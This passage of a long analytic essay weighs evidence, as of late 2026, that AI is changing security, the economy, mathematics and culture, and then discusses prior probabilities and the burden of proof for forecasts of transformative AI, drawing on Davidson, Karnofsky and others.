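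A company with enough engineers can fix far more flaws. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by its November update, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). That is more than four times the earlier rate. But a patch also shows attackers the flaw it fixes, which they can exploit against anyone who hasn't installed the patch yet. Google has found at least one operation in which AI turns new patches into working attacks with no human involved, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Anthropic will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it publishes them, partly because different models increasingly find the same ones.

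Attackers are also using AI against real targets. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It received more reports of such attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (ITPro, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Late that month an attack led the British welfare department to shut down its online services, though pensions and benefits were still reaching people. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack AI-enabled but did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

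Attackers still mostly exploit old weaknesses, and the NCSC stressed that none of those behind the autumn's attacks was new. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. So far AI has made ordinary hacking faster and cheaper, and the NCSC still advises patching quickly, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups.

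### The economy

Programming is the best place to look for economic effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, to agents that complete a whole task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all of them.

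| What the economists counted | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The developers wrote about thirteen times as much code per release. Readers will conclude that AI has transformed programming or that it is a useful tool, depending on whether they look only at the top or only at the bottom of the table.

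Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Somebody has to review the code, decide whether to include it and prepare the release, and those steps have not sped up nearly as much. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. To see what it implies, suppose that code and review matter equally and that

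output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3),

which is the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25. Let code, review and output all start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and the amount of review stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the amount of code becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. (The equal weights are an assumption for the example.) On this account, even a perfect code-writing machine would disappoint its owners until something also sped up the reviewing.

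*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality. But developers can also meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, so doubling the number doesn't necessarily mean twice as much useful software.

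It is also unclear whether anyone uses the extra software. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on two of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them. Either the additional apps are poor or people take time to discover good ones, and the economists can't yet tell which. Their data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

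These figures are far higher than older ones. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that put the gain at 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers. In a randomised trial that Demirer and colleagues cite, AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. The tools have improved a lot since then and have kept improving since the GitHub study appeared in May 2026, so its estimates may already be too low.

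Evidence on jobs is more limited. Some comes from call centres, where chatbots can answer many of the questions that workers handle. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), by the employment data company Revelio Labs, reported that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, though the timing alone can't show that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This is the hand weavers' problem on a small scale. The overall decline is modest, however, and in the Philippines the industry's own association counted about 60,000 more workers in call centres and similar firms in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was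 supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

World output has kept growing at about 3% a year, far below Davidson's 30%. This is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the whole economy, but parts of the economy could still have changed a lot. Suppose software makes up 3% of an economy and its makers ship 30% more over three years. If the extra software is as valuable as the old, total output rises by 0.9%, or 0.3% a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in growth. Growth figures also include the construction of data centres, so building AI can raise a country's growth before the country gains anything from using it.

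### Thought

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected AI to change knowledge itself, and in mathematics it has begun to. By 2026 OpenAI's newest model had scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, one of the hardest mathematical tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. AI was also solving problems that had no known answer. In July, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when equations can be reversed.

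The autumn's results were larger still. In October, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had used for years to argue that many problems have no fast solution. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some combination of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of values, but AI found a faster method. The release included a proof that a computer had checked line by line, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. An Anthropic model had found its own method ten days earlier with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, followed in November and was also found with AI. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem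 with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, remained open in early December.

Mathematics shows AI's effect on thought more clearly than most other fields. A proof is either right or wrong, and people had tried to find these proofs for decades, so nobody can attribute the results to an easy test.

The effect on mathematicians is harder to measure. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and recent graduates at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Worried people may be more likely to answer such a survey, and these answers reflect expectations rather than actual career losses. But almost all of the respondents answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and well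 before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, so they may be more worried now.

Mathematical ability can also do direct harm. The attack on HAWK was a discovery about symmetries of lattices that would have been a respectable theorem in another setting. An AI that can find deep proofs could also find weaknesses in cryptography.

People still need time to understand the results. Along with the HAWK attack, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Mythos Preview found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Proofs that a computer can check avoid much of this delay, although someone still has to make sure the computer checked the right statement.

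Much less is known about how AI affects the thinking of people who aren't mathematicians. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in spring 2026, 58.3% of the experts on the LEAP panel expected AI to make Americans better at difficult decisions over the next twenty years. Among the public, 36.9% expected people to get better at them and 39% expected them to get worse. These are forecasts, and they don't show that anyone's decisions have changed.

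*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled study of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. One group could ask an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 anything they liked. They solved 48% more of the practice problems than students without AI, but did 17% worse on a later exam without the chatbot, apparently because it had done the practising for them. Another group used a version that teachers had designed to give hints instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice than students without AI and about as well on the exam.

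AI can also teach well. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a good physics class at Harvard. Each of the 194 students tried both, and they learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The study covered two lessons with motivated students, so it can't show what years of such tutoring would do. Adults at work seem to face the same choice as the Turkish students. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), of Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of tools. Those who had AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who worked alone.

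These studies suggest that AI harms learning when it replaces the effort that learning takes and helps when it directs that effort. But the studies were short, and the two school and university studies used models that are now several generations old. Nobody has shown that AI makes a whole population reason better or worse. Showing this would take years and a comparison group that doesn't use AI, which is becoming hard to find.

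### Culture

AI has greatly increased the supply of cultural works. A study by Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that large language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while the average quality of new books declined. Demirer and colleagues also cite work on a stock image marketplace where AI added a large number of new images and displaced some existing sellers.

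In music, the supply of AI-generated tracks has far exceeded demand. In November 2025 the French streaming service Deezer reported that it received more than 50,000 entirely AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new deliveries. These tracks made up only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent, made by automated accounts to collect royalties. Comparing the share of deliveries with the share of listening is slightly unfair to AI, because listeners choose from the whole catalogue and new songs by people also struggle to compete with decades of old ones. Still, the figures resemble those for apps, where the number of new products rose sharply but use did not.

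Listeners seem to be indifferent to AI-generated songs for some reason other than how they sound. In an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, commissioned by Deezer, 97% failed to tell AI-generated songs from human ones in a short test. People may also care about who made a song, or they may already have enough music. If they mostly care about the maker, better models won't change their taste much.

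AI has probably had a larger effect on how people write. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked at 15 million summaries of biomedical papers for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT appeared, such as "delves". They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the summaries published in 2024. This is a minimum because the method can't detect authors who remove the telltale words.

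Some of the words ChatGPT favours seem to have passed into speech. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" and several other such words became abruptly more common in recorded academic talks after ChatGPT's release. Some speakers were no doubt reading scripts that AI had helped to write, but the researchers found signs of the change in unscripted podcasts too. The change is small, and it matters mainly as evidence that AI can influence how people speak.

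AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, could change culture more deeply. Common Sense Media (2025), an American organisation that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. AI companions had hardly existed three years before, but about four in five users still spent more time with their real friends.

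It isn't clear whether AI companions make people lonelier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use a chatbot daily for four weeks. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier by the end and spent less time with others. But they chose how long to use it, and loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. Most of the public shares the LEAP experts' pessimism about relationships, but only 50.9% of superforecasters expect people to become worse at forming them.

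The evidence about culture is weaker than the evidence about security, the economy or thought. Researchers can count songs and words, but they have no agreed way to measure whether a culture has become richer, more uniform or less human. Several of the best numbers are also from 2024 or 2025, before the current models came out.

### How the four areas compare

The areas differ in how far capability has turned into use.

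| Area | Clearest change in use | Where capability or supply is far ahead of use |
|---|---|---|
| Security | More AI-assisted attacks; over four times as many Microsoft fixes | AI broke into a hardened network only in a simulation; most of the open-source flaws it found still await repair |
| Economy | 30% more software releases | 17 times as much code, no more use of new apps |
| Thought | Proofs of famous open problems | Little sign yet of a change in how most people reason |
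| Culture | Three times as many new books; most American teenagers have tried AI companions | A third of new music, about 0.5% of listening |

AI has changed mathematics and security most. In the rest of the economy and in culture, it has mostly increased the amount of material produced, with a modest or unknown effect on what people buy, read or hear. It has not yet changed any of the four areas as a whole as much as electricity eventually changed the factory.

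The gains in capability fit a common cause very well, since the same general-purpose models are behind much of the progress. Mythos Preview found flaws in both software and HAWK, and GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy and solved nearly all of FrontierMath. If capabilities in these areas were independent, it would be quite a coincidence for them to have advanced so far in the same year.

AI's use in different areas is less closely linked, because the gains run into limits outside the models, often how much people can check. Maintainers can't examine every reported flaw, programmers can't review all the new code, and researchers needed a month to verify a week of cryptography work. The limit on human checking may be a second common cause, one that holds back several areas at once. If so, AI that people could trust to check work would speed up all of them at about the same time. Mathematics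 offers some support for this idea, since computers can already check proofs and AI's results have been most dramatic there.

Culture fits this pattern less well. Nobody needs to verify a song, but people have limited time to listen, and AI can't listen for them. Hospitals, courts and schools will have their own obstacles. So the evidence favours the more cautious version of the common-cause calculation, in which separate obstacles make it much less likely that AI transforms all four areas.

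## What probability to start from, and who must prove what

Two people can agree about everything AI had done by December 2026 and still disagree about whether it will transform the world, because they started from different probabilities. The one who started with a low probability will often quote a saying that the astronomer Carl Sagan made popular, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." On this view, the burden of proof falls entirely on people who expect transformative AI.

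The saying is sound if we treat it as a rule about prior probabilities, not about how strange a claim sounds. Evidence multiplies the prior odds of a claim by its likelihood ratio, so it makes the claim more likely than not only if that ratio is greater than the odds against the claim. If those odds are 999 to 1, the ratio must be above 999, but if they are 4 to 1, a ratio of 5 is enough.

Extraordinary evidence doesn't have to be dramatic. In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, any particular set has about a 1-in-14-million chance of winning. Yet people rightly believe the winning numbers they read in a newspaper, because newspapers nearly always print the correct numbers, and one that made a mistake would be very unlikely to print those particular numbers. *Strong evidence is common* argues more generally that evidence strong enough to overcome long odds may be less rare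 than people think. Such evidence is harder to get for forecasts, since nobody can look up the result.

The saying doesn't establish how improbable transformative AI was to begin with. Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, took up this question in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He had at first found such forecasts too wild to believe, but he came to think that this reaction is usually an appeal to an unnamed reference class. When a founder says that their startup will be the next Google, for example, listeners think of the huge number of startups that were not. People can check this reaction only once somebody names the class, because they can then ask whether it is the right one and what makes the new case different.

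Karnofsky defines transformative AI slightly differently, as AI that brings a "qualitatively different future", and he has in mind systems that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Those figures seem far too high when compared with several reference classes.

### The most important century

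The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", and that the next few centuries would be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. MacAskill (2020) argues that this isn't true in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) remarked that people who care most about the very long run tend to give the idea more than a 10% chance, and often more than 30%.

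Karnofsky sets out a simple argument for doubting that this is the most important century. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is about as long as our past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and only one of them can be the most important. So the prior probability that it is ours is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, that probability is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky himself puts the chance at 15% to 30%.

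Karnofsky replies that this century isn't picked at random. Anyone who expects humanity to last for billions of years has to think we are among the very first people, and what early people do can affect everyone who comes later. The world economy has also grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and it can't keep growing at today's rate beyond about another 80 centuries. He supposes that humanity will found a lasting civilisation across the galaxy in the next 1,000 centuries, and he treats the century when that happens as the most important. Any one century then has about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being that century.

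As he admits, this still leaves a large gap. He needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180 to get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, and about 430 to get to 30%. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of an influential time ambiguous. The definition is certainly hard to apply. If the wars of the twentieth century settled which countries would build AI, perhaps that century was the more influential one.

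But AI could transform the world without making this the most important century. Suppose the next 1,000 centuries contain fifty changes as large as the Industrial Revolution, each in a different century. An average century then has a 5% chance of containing one of them, but only a 0.1% chance of containing the most important one. Karnofsky estimates the two separately. He gives a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100. If it arrives, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, and if they do, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying the three gives about 17%. The argument that this century is unlikely to be the most important is a good reason to doubt the 17%, but little reason to doubt the two-thirds.

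### Seventy years of trying

Many people have a more down-to-earth doubt, which is that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since the 1950s and haven't managed it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to work out how much this should count. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began at a meeting in Dartmouth, and who has since heard only how much effort people put into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI yet. (He means programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost.)

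The French mathematician Laplace's rule for such problems treats the unknown yearly chance of success as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. After 64 years of failure, it gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the next 16 years. But it would also have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore used a much lower first-year chance.

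His rule is easiest to derive with imaginary years. Suppose someone in 1956 gave AGI a 1-in-300 chance of arriving in the first year. They can picture this as 300 imaginary years, one of which succeeded. Each real year without AGI adds one failure to the list. After n of them there are 300 + n years, still with only one success, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 300 + n. For any first-year chance f, the rule is

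chance in the next year = 1 / (n + 1/f).

(A fuller derivation spreads the person's belief over every possible yearly chance, using what statisticians call a beta distribution, and arrives at the same formula.)

By the end of 2020 there had been 65 failed years, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 365. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 was 1 in 366, and so on. The chance that fifteen years in a row would fail was

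364/365 × 365/366 × … × 378/379 = 364/379,

because everything in between cancels. That is 96%, which leaves a 4% chance of AGI.

The 65 years of failure matter little here. Without them, the same person would have given AGI a 4.8% chance of arriving in the next fifteen years. Someone who always expected AGI to take centuries learns almost nothing when it fails to appear in a few decades. An optimist who started at 1 in 50 learns more, and their estimate drops from 23% to 12%. So people who give AGI a very low chance in the next few decades can't justify that by pointing to past failure. They must have thought AGI extremely hard from the start, and they need to give a reason for that.

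Davidson drew his own arguments from several reference classes. One was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. A first-year chance of 1 in 300 gives such a project a 25% chance of success within a century. Another class was famous mathematical conjectures, which have had about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in any given year. He thought each of these arguments was fairly weak, and favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

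A reader commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the rule should apply equally to mind reading or ending ageing. Davidson had worried that if scientists were trying to build ten such technologies and the rule gave each a good chance, it would predict more revolutions than anyone has ever seen. This was one reason he kept the first-year chance below 1 in 100, though he had little confidence in the exact limit.

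A harsher comment, on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, calls the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. Research is indeed not a series of random trials, but Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe uncertainty about how much effort AGI will take. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with the simple rule to within a factor of about two. The choice of f, which is mostly a judgment, affects the result much more than the decision to model research as trials.

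### Counting researchers and computers

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because a fast-growing field gets more done in a year. Davidson's second version of the rule counts each 1% increase in total research done so far as one attempt. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole. A year of AI research therefore contains about 2.5 times as many attempts as a year in a typical field. If we multiply both the 65 past years and the 15 future years by 2.5, the 4% becomes 7.5%. Davidson gets 8% because he counts one more future year.

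A third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to train a single AI system. That amount grows faster still, because chips get cheaper while companies spend more, and this version gave about 15%. Davidson combined the three versions, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and gave less weight to any version under which AGI was likely before 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (with a reasonable range of 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100.

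Since 2021 the inputs have grown much faster than Davidson assumed. His central estimate was that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2036. The research group Epoch AI calculated that, on the existing trend, the largest runs would cost more than that by 2027. The most expensive run so far is still in the hundreds of millions, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, but that is about ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023. Epoch AI (2026) reports that computing power for training has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 in 2020. Davidson's assumptions about prices and spending imply an increase of about 22,000 times by 2036. His rule measures growth in factors of ten, and on that scale AI companies have already achieved about three-quarters of the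 increase. Total spending has risen even more steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

This growth means that more attempts are coming soon, but also that many more have already failed. Davidson calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, his 8% would fall to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would be left before 2036. By his demanding definition, nobody had built it by then. But his calculation used his old assumptions about spending, so the faster growth should push the figure back up somewhat. Today the rule probably gives a figure between 5% and 8%.

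None of this takes account of what AI can do. Davidson deliberately left that evidence out for people to add afterwards, so it would be a mistake to quote his 8% as a forecast. It would also be a mistake to count the growth in computing power twice, once in the prior and again as evidence.

### Two centuries of steady growth, or ten thousand years of acceleration

Economic history can supply a much lower prior. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than two centuries. The AI that Karnofsky describes might make it grow by 100% a year or more. Growth has never been that fast, and if it were about to be, we might expect it to be picking up by now, which it isn't. Karnofsky finds this argument reasonable, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that such AI will arrive by 2036.

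He replies that two centuries are a small part of the record. In early farming societies output may have taken something like a thousand years to double, and it now takes about 23. Suppose growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next three take 500, 250 and 125, and any number of doublings fits within 2,000 years. Growth can't really become infinite on a fixed date, but a model like this predicts an explosion until something stops it. Karnofsky cites David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which fitted a model of accelerating growth to the historical data and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

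A feedback loop plausibly explains the acceleration. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop broke when people in rich countries began to have fewer children. AI that could do research might restore it, because a richer economy could build more researchers.

Roodman warned readers to take the projection loosely, since his model doesn't fully fit an event as sudden as the Industrial Revolution. Scholars also disagree about whether the data show continuous acceleration or a few separate eras, each with faster growth than the last. If the eras are separate, there are only two or three jumps and no curve to extend. World growth was also faster in the 1960s than it is now, although the economy has since doubled several times. We wouldn't expect that from a model in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

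So the history of growth doesn't give us a usable starting probability. Davidson's separate report on explosive growth concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible. Two centuries of steady growth should count heavily against explosive growth in the next few years, but much less against it in 2090. They count only against forecasts of explosive growth, and AI could match the Industrial Revolution without it, since growth then was slow by today's standards.

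### How often a technology changes everything

People who compare AI with steam and electricity use a reference class with a higher prior. If we count the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors, there have been three great general-purpose technologies in about 250 years, or one about every 80 years. At that rate, the chance that another arrives is about 17% in any fifteen years and about 60% in 75 years. This makes it fairly easy to believe that AI is one of them, especially as people already use it in many kinds of work. But a general-purpose technology can change the world much less than the Industrial Revolution did, as semiconductors arguably have.

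Changes on that larger scale are much rarer. If farming and industry are the only two in about 10,000 years, and every year is equally likely to bring one, the chance in the next fifteen years is 0.3%. Davidson also worked from two past transformations, but he assumed that a year with more technical progress is more likely to produce one. That seems right, because a year of modern research yields far more inventions than a year in the Bronze Age. His assumption gives a chance of about 1 in 130 for a recent year, or 11% over fifteen years. The same two events support priors that differ by a factor of more than thirty. Davidson used his figure only as an upper limit for AGI, since the next transformation might come from some other technology.

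Some reference classes are broader than any of these. Karnofsky mentions the many people throughout history who have claimed that their own cause was hugely important, most of whom must have been wrong. Others use the long record of excited predictions about AI. Karnofsky objects to the broadest classes because some people will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule that would make even those people certain they don't is dangerous.

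His objection is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't make the claim any more probable. A rule of always answering "this is not the most important century" would be right 999 times out of 1,000. The problem is that the harm from its one mistake might outweigh the benefit of being right the other 999 times.

### The case for a heavy burden

Fisher and Severini think people underestimate how much believers in transformation have to prove. They argue that to justify the belief that AGI is on the horizon, someone has to show that intelligence can exist outside biology and that we could recognise it, that history is regular enough over long periods to support predictions, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. They don't think science can settle any of these questions. "Strong" transformationalists have to be certain of all three answers, and Fisher and Severini think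 that certainty requires something closer to faith.

Critics of exponential forecasts have good evidence for doubting that progress must speed up. They cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every thirteen years, so that it takes more and more researchers to keep progress at the same pace. They also cite work on bottlenecks, where slow innovation in one industry holds back others that depend on it. But the critics' own forecasts can also be wrong. Theodore Modis, who argues that most growth follows an S-curve and levels off, fitted such a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at around 72%. In the United States it is now around 92%.

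A forecaster's burden of proof should depend on how confident the forecast is. Someone who gives each of the three conditions a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, still gets a 22% chance that all three hold. Anyone who puts the chance of transformative AI below 1% is also making a confident claim about the distant future. If long-range prediction is as hard as Fisher and Severini say, that person has a burden of proof too.

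The three conditions are also stricter than they need to be. The attack on HAWK worked whether or not a machine can have what a philosopher would call genuine intelligence, and a machine that did most paid work would transform the economy whether or not it had such intelligence. Progress only has to continue until it produces systems that can do such work, so an S-curve that levels off above that point would be enough, and an endless exponential isn't needed. It is fair to ask whether progress will level off too early, but that is partly an empirical question.

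Another reason they give for caution is that if governments and companies come to believe AGI is inevitable, each will rush to build it first, which may help make the belief true. This is a good reason to be careful about how people talk about AI, but it doesn't show that AGI is unlikely, and if anything it suggests the opposite.

### How far evidence can move each starting point

The reference classes give very different prior probabilities. The argument about centuries gives about 0.1%, though for a stronger claim than transformative AI. Davidson's rule gives roughly 5% for AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The table shows how evidence of different strengths changes each prior.

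| Prior probability | Likelihood ratio of 3 | Likelihood ratio of 10 | Likelihood ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% | 96% |

A person who gives the claim a starting probability of 0.1% can accept very strong evidence for it and still think it unlikely, while a person who starts at 20% needs a likelihood ratio of only a little over 4 to think it more likely than not.

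To move from Davidson's 20% prior for AGI by 2100 to his own two-thirds for transformative AI, Karnofsky needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. To move from Davidson's 13% by 2060 to his own 50%, he needed a ratio of about 7. (The comparison is rough, because transformative AI might arrive without AGI.) Neither ratio requires extraordinary evidence, and by 2021 he had a survey of AI researchers and a study that compared the computing needs of AI with those of brains and evolution. Whether these deserved a combined ratio of 7 or 8 is open to argument, but that is modest compared with the 180 or more he needed for the claim about the most important century.

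In 2022, Simon and Vasco checked Karnofsky's figures in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* and found them reasonable given his sources. They fairly criticized him for not clearly defining transformative AI or saying how much weight he gave each source. They also tried averaging the sources, giving more weight to those with a narrower range of dates, and Davidson's report got only about 5% of the weight. This treats Davidson's prior as a competing forecast. If the prior is a starting point, the other evidence should multiply its odds, which averaging doesn't do.

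The likelihood ratios of two pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent, both when we suppose the claim is true and when we suppose it is false. Suppose AI's progress in mathematics and in hacking each had a likelihood ratio of 10. The same models achieved both, so anyone who had seen the progress in mathematics should have been less surprised by the progress in hacking. The combined ratio would therefore be lower than 100, perhaps not much above 10. The likelihood ratio also depends on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. Clever machines are weaker evidence of a coming transformation if we would also expect to see them in a world where AI ends up about as important as the internet.

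### Believing a claim and guarding against it

Pigliucci and Boudry (2013) argue in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes* that the burden of proof should fall on the side that background knowledge makes less probable, and that this knowledge should come from experts so that it isn't just a matter of taste. They reject the common rule that the burden falls on whoever makes the positive claim, because anyone can reword a positive claim as a negative one. "AI will transform the world" and "the world will carry on much as it is" are both positive claims, so the rule would put the burden on both sides.

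That works well for visiting aliens, since astronomers broadly agree about interstellar travel, but less well for AI. Karnofsky observes in *AI Timelines* that there is no settled field of expertise in when transformative AI will arrive. He doesn't think AI researchers can fill the gap alone, any more than oil or solar companies could be left to forecast climate change. Pigliucci and Boudry suggest that when experts are silent, the burden of proof arguably falls on whoever makes the new claim. But experts do give views on AI, though they disagree, and many give transformation a substantial chance.

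Pigliucci and Boudry also separate an evidential burden, which concerns what to believe, from a prudential one, which concerns what to do when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. A smoke alarm should go off even when there is probably no fire, because missing a real fire can kill people, while a false alarm is a nuisance. A criminal court requires strong proof before it convicts, because convicting an innocent person seems worse than freeing a guilty one. Neither practice changes the probability that there is a fire or that the defendant is guilty.

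The two burdens can differ greatly. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a $10 billion safety programme would have a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, since 1% of a tenth of $10 trillion is $10 billion. Someone could be almost 99% sure that the catastrophe won't happen and still be right to pay for the programme. If the programme cost $500 billion and worked no better, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 50%.

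Karnofsky relies on this difference when he answers people who want to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts agree. He argues that if transformative AI is coming soon, there may not be time for a field of that size to form. He also thinks publishing the case and acting on it is the best way to attract critics who can find its flaws, and that people who always wait for a consensus will never be among the first to notice a serious problem. These are reasons to prepare and investigate, but they would apply almost as well to a false alarm, so they shouldn't raise anyone's probability estimate.

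Precautionary arguments also need some limit, because an inventive person can describe a terrible outcome for almost anything. Pigliucci and Boudry warn that people who ignore prior probabilities can use the precautionary principle to paralyse public policy. They also question the stakes in Pascal's wager, which says people should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly disbelieving might be infinite. A prior of 5% for AGI by 2036 is far larger than the tiny probability that Pascal's wager needs. It is high enough to justify testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, which costs little. To justify stopping AI research altogether, someone would also have to show that AGI is likely enough to lead to disaster, that stopping would prevent it, and that the danger outweighs the medicines and wealth people would give up.

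## How earlier predictions turned out, and how far to trust those who predict

Many people doubt forecasts about AI because so many earlier forecasts failed. Experts once promised undersea colonies, nearly free electricity and thinking machines by about 1980. Believers in AI can answer that other forecasts underestimated new technology. For example, Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

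Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, found that most arguments about long-range forecasting take this form. People who think it works list a few predictions that came true, and people who think it doesn't list a few that failed badly, as Muehlhauser (2019) remarks in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

### What the famous cases leave out

Some predicted transformations happen, as with computers in business, and others don't, as with undersea colonies. People also dismiss transformations that later happen, as Ballmer did, and ones that never come. Hardly anyone remembers the correct dismissals. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein rightly predicted that nobody would invent time travel, but got little credit because the prediction seemed so obvious.

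An invented record of 100 inventions shows why all four outcomes matter.

| | Changed the world | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Experts predicted that it would | 8 | 12 |
| Experts dismissed it | 2 | 78 |

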